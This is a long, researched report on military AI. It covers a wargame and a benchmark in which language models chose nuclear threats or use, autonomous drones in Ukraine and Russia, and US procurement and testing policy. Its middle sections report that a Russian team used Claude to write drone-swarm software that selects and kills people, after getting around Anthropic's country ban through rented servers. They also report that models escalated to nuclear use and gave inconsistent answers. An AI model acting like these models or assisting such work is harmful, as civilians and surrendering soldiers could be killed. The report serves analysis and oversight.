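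GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them but in only 17 per cent of open-ended games. Against the other models, it won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four open-ended games. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look restrained. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

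The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Escalating was therefore a way to win, which partly explains the 95 per cent figure.

Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model selected a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were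 threats, and no model selected nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

This is far lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 decisions by the two sides together. A choice that is rare in a single question can become likely over a long crisis. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The remaining gap to 95 per cent probably comes from the rules of Payne's game and from each side's reactions to the other.

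The benchmark's most practical result is that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some variation was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and ran the models at a setting that allows random differences. But a commander who asks only once cannot know whether the model would usually have given a different answer. Answers also varied by country, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English.

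Four of the benchmark's seven authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, but they have released their prompts and answers for others to check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these studies, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The effects of deadlines, wording and repetition are more useful, because they indicate what to vary when testing a new model.

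### What the public accepts

Public opinion may influence how much human control governments feel obliged to keep. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

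| | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest automation | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| Middle | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Highest automation | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

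In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses, and support for the lethal ones fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous system had the least support everywhere, but its average rating was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues described it to respondents as a defence system, and they expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

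Support for military AI depended mostly on people's views of AI in general. Each extra point on the scale for AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but they supported military AI as a whole almost as much as others did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy who had it.

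The survey excluded Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these systems. Its questions also did not specify how a person would check the AI's suggestions. Someone who accepts AI that identifies possible targets may be imagining that an analyst reviews them carefully, so the results are weak evidence that the public would accept a review lasting a few seconds.

### Control or command

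In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control is the wrong aim for armed forces because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage every step. They want people to command robots instead, as the robots become more capable and outnumber their operators.

Their model is *mission command*, a practice rooted in the Prussian army and adopted by NATO as its general approach. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result wanted, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. This depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and what the doctrine calls disciplined initiative.

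| | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Reviewers learn how the system fails and practise refusing its output | Commanders learn to state intent and limits that a machine can follow, and units train with it until they know its competence |
| Interface | Shows the evidence behind a target and offers a way to reject it or halt the attack | Translates intent into instructions and warns when the system may leave its limits |
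| Time | Enough to examine each attack, or to set tight limits before launch | Mostly before the mission, with less supervision during it |

The criticism is fair if control means that someone must approve every movement of every robot, but most supporters of control ask for less. The ICRC, for instance, accepts control through limits on targets, area and duration that people set before launch, which resemble a commander's orders. The two camps are therefore closer on this point than one might expect from the change of name.

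Human subordinates and machines differ more on trust. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, recognise that the situation has changed, refuse to shoot at a school and stand trial for the decision. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They ask whether several principles of mission command can apply to machines, and answer "Yes and No". The Australian doctrine they draw on bases trust on competence in the assigned task. For a machine, that means known error rates in the conditions of use, so commanders would need to test it more before a mission to make up for supervising it less during the mission. The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark would be poor subordinates by this standard, since they often responded differently to the same question.

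Command may suit a group of robots that must keep operating after jamming cuts its radio link. It gives less reason to reduce human review of targets that software proposes to a headquarters, where a person can still check the evidence before anyone fires.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) proposes that governments train and employ "integrators", specialists who fit an AI system into an organisation's procedures and explain its limits to users. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the role would be similar in targeting, where integrators would work alongside the human reviewer. As a warning, it cites the US officials who discussed an upcoming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone with automatic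 contact updates was suitable for such a discussion.

Müller and colleagues also point out that leaders who go to war cannot learn from experience whether the AI's advice was good, because nobody can find out what would have happened without the war. Participants in the aircraft experiment, by contrast, received feedback after every practice round.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Training in AI and military decisions | Suggestive: cadets outperformed civilians, but no study has assigned the training at random |
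| Telling reviewers how well tested the software is | Tested: it changed how often cadets followed the advice, although the advice was no better |
| Interfaces that make users verify output independently | Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that favours them; the aircraft experiments did not compare interfaces |
| More time for each review | Pathologists relied on AI more under time pressure; neither aircraft experiment compared seconds with minutes |
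| Benchmarks before a force adopts a language model | They show differences between models, but not whether a better score leads staff to better decisions |
| Trained integrators | Proposed, with historical examples |
| Meaningful human command | Proposed, with a fictional scenario |

Longer reviews and independent verification are the remedies that slow an army the most, and they are among those with the least military evidence. An army could test both by giving serving targeting staff recorded cases whose correct answers it knows. It would vary the review time at random and have half the staff judge the evidence before they see the software's recommendation. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey, and a realistic version would take longer.

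## 2024 to 2026: drones that attack without an operator in Ukraine

In Ukraine, enemy jamming of the radio link can cut off a drone pilot's video seconds before impact, so an army cannot give the pilot more time to check a target, as it can for a reviewer at a headquarters. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by moving decisions from the pilot to a small computer on the drone. The computer usually only finishes an attack that a person began, but in a few cases since 2024 it has reportedly chosen the target as well.

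### Why jamming led to autonomy

Most of this development concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. FPV drones became both sides' main way to hit enemy vehicles in 2023, according to a Reuters report published in the Kyiv Post in summer 2024. Both armies then protected their vehicles and soldiers with jammers. When a jammer cuts a drone off from its pilot, the drone falls to the ground or flies straight on. Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the government's technology body Brave1, told Reuters that his team was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone.

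Both sides also use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures to the cables are being developed. Software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight is cheap by comparison. Makarchuk put the cost of a simple version at about $150 per drone, and by 2025 the head of a Ukrainian non-profit quoted as little as $25.

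The other pressure is a shortage of people. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Ukrainian frontline units were at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Each pilot can also handle only a few aircraft. The chief executive of Swarmer, which sells software for coordinating drones, told Reuters that human pilots struggled with operations involving more than five drones.

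Jamming and the shortage of pilots justify different amounts of autonomy. If the pilot can see the target before the link fails, software that finishes the attack is enough to overcome the jamming. This software does little to relieve the shortage, because each attack still needs a pilot. A drone that finds its own targets addresses both problems and is the only option if jamming begins before the target comes into view.

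### What a person still decides

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote piloting | Little or nothing | Which target to attack, and whether to continue, until impact |
| Terminal guidance | Follows an object the pilot has marked and steers the drone into it | Which target to attack; whether to break off, but only while the link works |
| Search within an area | Looks for certain types of object, picks one and attacks it | Whether to launch, where and when the drone may search, and what types of target it may attack |

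Only the last of these is an autonomous weapon, but terminal guidance also reduces human control, and more so as it improves. CSIS's March 2025 paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which Ukrainian drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. A longer lock-on range lets the pilot commit the drone to a target before it reaches the jammers, but also leaves more time for a civilian to walk into its path when nobody can call it off.

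Drones that coordinate with each other don't necessarily choose their own targets. Swarmer's software lets a group of drones plan its movements together, but a person still approves the strikes. A single drone can choose its own target without being connected to any others.

According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones can already detect and destroy incoming Russian drones under rules that people set beforehand, without a person approving each attack. This is the easiest use of autonomy to justify, because the target has nobody on board, waiting can get people on the ground killed, and US policy makes a similar exception for defence against massed attacks. The main dangers are hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft and dropping debris on people below.

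Terminal guidance spread more slowly than the publicity suggested. In October 2024 an official told Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to guide drones to their targets (The Star, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*, 2024). But the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying that year were only about one in 200 of the nearly two million it built. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of June 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that by 2026 Ukrainian units were striking targets with more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems. The ministry wants to equip every frontline drone with the technology.

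### How much more often do AI drones hit?

The widely repeated claim that AI has raised the hit rate of Ukrainian FPV drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent is probably a prediction retold as a result. In the 2024 Reuters report, Makarchuk said that most FPV units hit their target 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that new pilots could manage as little as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones "could" reach about 80. Reuters mentioned no trial behind the 30–50 per cent figure or the 80. In October 2025, Kirichenko wrote that AI had "already boosted" accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80, but gave no source, and the figures match Makarchuk's exactly.

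CSIS gives different figures, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and describes this as a three- to fourfold increase. That is correct only if the starting rate is 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the increase would be seven- or eightfold. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites another estimate in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, that AI can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

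The starting hit rate matters a great deal to an army deciding what to buy. If one hit destroys the target and every attempt has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones needed is one divided by the hit rate.

| Hit rate without AI | Drones needed per hit | Drones saved if AI raises the rate to 80 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 8.75 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 3.75 |
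| 30 per cent | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 0.75 |

CSIS reports that forces with autonomous navigation often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That reduction is plausible for beginners, who can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. A skilled unit that already hits half the time uses about two drones per target, so it would save less than one even if autonomous navigation raised its hit rate to 80 per cent.

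Nobody has published a definition of a hit. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. A near miss may still disable a lorry, but it can also kill bystanders. None of the estimates includes attacks on the wrong object, so even if the hit rate were 80 per cent, it would not show that AI makes drones safer for civilians.

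Comparing drones with and without AI can also mislead because units may save AI drones for particular targets, and jamming changes from month to month. A fair test would switch terminal guidance on or off at random for the same pilots under the same jamming, and count every launch. Ukraine probably has much of the data for this, because its forces record many missions and attacks in Delta.

### The test near Bakhmut

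On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, which retells the account, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to a pilot and no video feed. Kokhanovskyy's side called this setting "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

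Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated it.

His account is the only public evidence for the deaths. He had first-hand knowledge, but also a commercial reason to advertise what his drones can do. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for a March 2025 paper and concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Both accounts can be accurate if the test was a secret one-off, and a single attack by ten drones could easily have been one.

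Even if every detail is correct, the inspection afterwards could show only what the drones had hit, not whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones found them, or how many objects the software had examined and ignored. The test therefore shows at most that such drones can kill, and it provides no error rate.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, summarises the evidence from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

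The drones were Molniyas, which look like small model aeroplanes. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its terrain images and code. They said the code showed what types of target the makers had trained the drone to recognise.

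The investigators believe that people sent the drone to the filling station and that it was supposed to choose a final target there, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded before reaching a target.

The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The evidence that it was choosing its own target depends more on Ukrainian officials' reading of the code. Times reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian misconduct. Still, it had found similar wreckage before July, and says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

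Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That description can mislead, because on the available account the software did not select the three people. The drone crashed while looking for a propane tank, and the AI may have determined where it exploded, but people had chosen to attack the filling station. Meduza mentions no military use that would have made the station a lawful target. A more reliable drone would have struck propane tanks in a city and might have killed more people.

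### Attack software from freelance developers

Such software can also come from outside state laboratories. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, describes a small team in Russia that used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. The project began in mid-May 2026. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team got around Anthropic's ban on users in Russia by routing its traffic through rented servers.

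Anthropic judges that the developers were freelancers doing a mix of civilian and military work, not a state body. It linked them to nine accounts, eight of which they used only for ordinary jobs. The developers claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company banned the accounts.

The team tested its software in simulation and on real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report any flight or attack, or connect the project to the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Anthropic can see what customers ask its model to do, but not what they do elsewhere with the answers, so the project may have gone further than the company knows. It may equally have been a demonstration to attract funding.

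The developers made the training data from combat footage from Ukraine, sorting targets into "enemy" and "friendly" and putting Russian systems on a list not to be attacked. Most worryingly, Anthropic mentions no category for civilians or for soldiers who have surrendered. A drone with only two labels would have to classify a farmer as either enemy or friendly.

The same report says Russian hackers stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, using methods that match those of a known state espionage group. CSIS had called encrypting onboard software an important way for Ukraine to keep its lead, because Russia can copy hardware within weeks, but encryption on the drone gives little protection if the software is stolen from its maker.

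### The Defence AI Center and the argument from survival

On 17 March 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry launched the Defense AI Center "A1" to bring AI into the armed forces more systematically. Its tasks include analysing combat data and shortening the targeting cycle. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine adopts AI on battlefield with UK support* (2026) reports that Britain is contributing £500,000, a small sum compared with the $2.8 billion Ukraine allocated to attack drones in 2025.

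Danylo Tsvok, who previously held the government's top civilian AI post, runs the centre. He told the Associated Press that Ukraine must decide faster than a larger and richer enemy, and that AI is therefore "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival" (Sentinel Colorado, 2026). He expects that within three to five years, weapons will work together in a network, using a shared picture of the battlefield. He told Reuters that this would lead to a "war of operating systems" with Russia (Cyprus Mail, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare*, 2026).

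The shortage of soldiers makes this argument hard to dismiss, and the argument is strongest for machines that keep people out of danger without choosing whom to kill. President Zelenskyy said that ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including supply runs and medical evacuations. The argument also holds for terminal guidance, which keeps drones useful under jamming while a person picks the target. To justify drones that search for people by themselves, Ukraine would have to show that they save its soldiers' lives in a way that remotely piloted drones cannot. The Bakhmut test, which involved a couple of soldiers and a truck, does not show that.

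Tsvok said that the aim is efficiency, not "reaching 100% autonomy". But according to The Cipher Brief, Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, wanted first to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately to make the drones fully autonomous. Some soldiers disagree with that goal. A pilot from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade told Kirichenko that AI may help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat, and a soldier from another brigade said that nobody should trust algorithms with human lives.

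### What the two governments permit

Ukraine's stated policy is that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage, but that cannot be right, because the ministry openly promotes terminal guidance, in which AI steers the drone during its final approach.

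The policy has gaps. Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons in 2025, according to CSIS, and UNITED24 Media found in August 2026 that Ukraine still had no official framework for deploying them. Octopus interceptors operate without approval for each attack. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. The tests are hard to reconcile with the policy unless someone confirms each target or the ministry exempts experiments. Tsvok has conceded that AI may eventually outpace human decisions, according to Minute Mirror's *Ukraine's defence AI chief warns of 'war of operating systems'*.

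Russia has made less effort to promise restraint. Small Wars Journal groups it with the United States and China as powers that tend to resist new binding rules because they want to keep their flexibility and military edge. The makers of at least one Russian drone, the Tyuvik, say it strikes targets chosen by its operators, much like Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance. But the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, examined a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own.

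Both countries are therefore reportedly testing target selection in places where people live. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that they now test it on the battlefield.

### Control after the link is lost

Once a drone is out of contact, its owners can control it only through limits set before launch. Limits on area and time work best together. A commander who has just watched an empty trench can reasonably predict what a drone will find there in the next five minutes, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the search covers more ground or lasts longer. Ukraine plans an unmanned "kill zone" 15 kilometres deep along the front, and wants to extend it to 40. Nobody could watch an area that size closely enough to know that every moving person in it is a soldier.

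An area limit also works only if the drone can determine its position. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the pilot's signal, so newer drones compare the ground below with stored maps. If the comparison fails, the drone may search the wrong area. The limit does not protect people inside the area either. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently reached the right site, and the people it killed were nearby.

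Limiting a drone to certain types of target protects civilians much better for some types than for others. Civilians do not own howitzers, so a drone that attacks only howitzers will rarely target a civilian, although the blast can still kill people nearby. It is far harder to tell whether a car is being used by soldiers or civilians. Kirichenko (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?*, points out that Russia sends civilian cars into battle and that some of its soldiers have worn Ukrainian uniforms. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports troops putting on civilian clothes to avoid drones. If a force responds by adding cars or people in civilian clothes to the list of targets, it will attack civilians as well.

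A drone that is allowed to attack people is the most dangerous case, even where no civilians remain. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who clearly show that they want to surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds, as long as they stop fighting and do not try to escape. One captured Russian told interviewers that he had seen only drones until he surrendered, so a soldier who wants to give up may be able to signal only to a camera. A pilot with a working video link can see raised hands and turn the drone away. A disconnected drone can turn away only if its makers have designed it to recognise surrender, and the setting Kokhanovskyy described, in which the drone kills everything it sees, makes no exception for surrender.

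Wounded soldiers may be at even greater risk. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuation in Ukraine now takes one to three days. During that time, an injured man may lie in an area where drones are searching for people, and on camera he may look much like a soldier taking cover. Ground robots that collect the wounded may also look like those that carry machine guns.

An operator cannot recall a drone while the link is down. The nearest substitute is a rule, set before launch, for what the drone does when it loses contact. It can abandon the attack, continue to a target that a person has already chosen, or start looking for a target itself. The Pentagon's 2012 directive ruled out the third option for semi-autonomous weapons. An army at war will not accept the first, because jamming would then be enough to stop any attack. The second is a reasonable compromise if the target is a tank or gun and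 the remaining flight lasts seconds rather than minutes.

A post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. The evidence from Ukraine supports this distinction. The usual limits offer real protection when the target is a distinctive piece of equipment, but none of them enables a drone to determine whether a person is still fighting.

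Lost links also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) explains that Ukrainian law, like international law, makes both drone operators and their commanders answerable for unlawful attacks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that accountability breaks down when a drone loses contact, because its operators chose a category of target and never saw the victim. It also argues that a commander whose drone kills someone unforeseeably is unlikely to face trial.

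That is true of an unexpected malfunction, but less true of a commander who releases a drone that attacks every person it sees in a place where civilians live, since those deaths are easy to foresee. Proof is often hard to get, because a disconnected drone sends back no video and the explosion may destroy whatever it recorded. Ukrainian experts could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for only because its makers had left the computer unencrypted. An army that follows CSIS's advice to encrypt its software would prevent such an inspection. The army could still keep a copy of the software and settings it loaded before each launch, with the name of the officer who approved them. Jamming would not affect that record, but investigators would need the army's permission to see it.

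## 2025 and 2026: faster procurement and what happens to testing and review

Ukraine bought weapons quickly because Russia had invaded it. By 2025, governments not facing invasion wanted to buy at the same pace. Sweden let its arms-buying agency work with Ukraine's, according to an essay by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that the British defence minister Luke Pollard called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wanted to cut six-year purchases to two years.

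*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 SIPRI study by Goussac and Boulanin, attributes the push for faster procurement to rivalry between the United States and China, reports of AI in recent wars, and lobbying by industry. In one of those wars, in 2020, Azerbaijan overwhelmed Armenian air defences with AI-enabled loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target. Representatives of Palantir and the arms maker Anduril, which both sell AI products, told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies develop products in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin add that there is too little precise information to judge how much AI contributed to the recent wars. Governments are therefore copying Ukraine's fast procurement without knowing how much of its success came from AI, or which of the steps it shortened were safe to shorten.

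### The steps of a purchase

In traditional procurement, each step ends before the next begins, and the buyer assumes the requirement will stay the same throughout. This suits ships and aircraft. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Fast-track routes shorten some steps and run others in parallel.

| Step | Ordinary purchase | Fast track |
| --- | --- | --- |
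| Requirement | Staff define a military need and turn it into technical specifications | Buyers start from existing products; Ukrainian units can choose from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 |
| Contract | Officials invite bids, compare them and negotiate | The Pentagon can sign prototype agreements outside the usual federal purchasing rules |
| Testing | Engineers check the product against the specifications, then troops try it in realistic conditions | Troops receive a basic version early, and their experience replaces some of the testing |
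| Legal review | Lawyers examine a nearly finished weapon | The duty remains, but lawyers have less time and the product is still changing |
| Fielding | Forces wait for the complete product | Forces accept a partial solution and improve it |
| Updates | Rare, and each one is a project | Frequent, often straight from the supplier |

The clearest time savings come from awarding contracts faster, which does not make a program less accurate. Since April 2026, Britain has had a three-month procurement process for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Before that, the Ministry of Defence took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The comparison makes the reform look better than it is, since the old average presumably includes warships.

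Testing is harder to speed up than procurement, because some failures appear only in new terrain or against new enemy tactics. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and promised to follow its directive on autonomous weapons. Goussac and Boulanin found no explanation in public documents of how officials could fit thorough legal, safety and ethical review into that schedule.

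Letting individual units buy their own software creates another risk. The SIPRI essay warns that they may do so without review by anyone who understands AI well enough to see through a sales pitch.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments can buy AI quickly and responsibly if they redesign the procurement process for both. Buyers would first ask whether something simpler than AI would meet their need. They would write limits such as an acceptable error rate into the requirement, publish what they expect of suppliers, and keep their own experts or trusted outsiders to test suppliers' claims. Named officials would be accountable for each decision. Clear expectations could save time, because suppliers can design for them from the start instead of rebuilding a finished product.

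This is sensible, but mostly untested. The study draws on documents, interviews and a workshop, and it gives no example of a state that bought military AI faster and tested it equally well. It also reports difficulty establishing how the states it examined apply their responsible-AI principles in fast-track purchases.

### The American "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy directs every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".

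Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to make new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. None of these measures is an error rate, although the measure of mission effects could include one.

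The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He could mean obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or the tests themselves. In the same passage he complains of policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes the second reading more likely.

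Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend. His judgement may be right for a program that summarises supply reports, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but it is much harder to defend for one that recommends targets. The strategy does not distinguish between these uses.

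Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A computer can put thousands of stored questions to a new model within days, as in the nuclear decision-making benchmark, which tested eight models. Testing whether targeting staff notice the model's mistakes takes longer because the staff have to take part.

The strategy also changes what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". In the 2020 principles, the phrase covered human judgment, reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. In his section on the subject, Hegseth instead objects to "ideological 'tuning'" and to suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The strategy does not repeal the 2020 principles, but it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

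Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. At the end of that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, partly in response to slow purchasing (Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, he reissued guidance meant to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. By 2 December, an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing the new command (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

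### Fewer testers and an overdue directive

In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services run most trials, but the office approves their test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress, so the cut mainly weakened the independent check. It is less clear what happened to the staff who worked on responsible AI. The January strategy changes the guidance they used but gives no staffing figures.

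The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is also due for revision. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

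A yearly review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but its effect depends on what officials remove from the policy. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might then withdraw permission for US forces to use its bases or airspace. An enemy could try to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

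In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating rather than replacing the directive's definitions, which determine what goes through senior review.

The presidential memorandum gave officials 120 days both to speed up the purchase of AI models and to submit standard methods for testing them. It also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Under its demanding definition, a robust system must maintain its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended.

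Congress may make some of the testing rules harder to remove. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require human judgment over autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, but it does not specify what human judgment involves. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive these rules if they became law.

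### Hegseth's urgency and Bradley's caution

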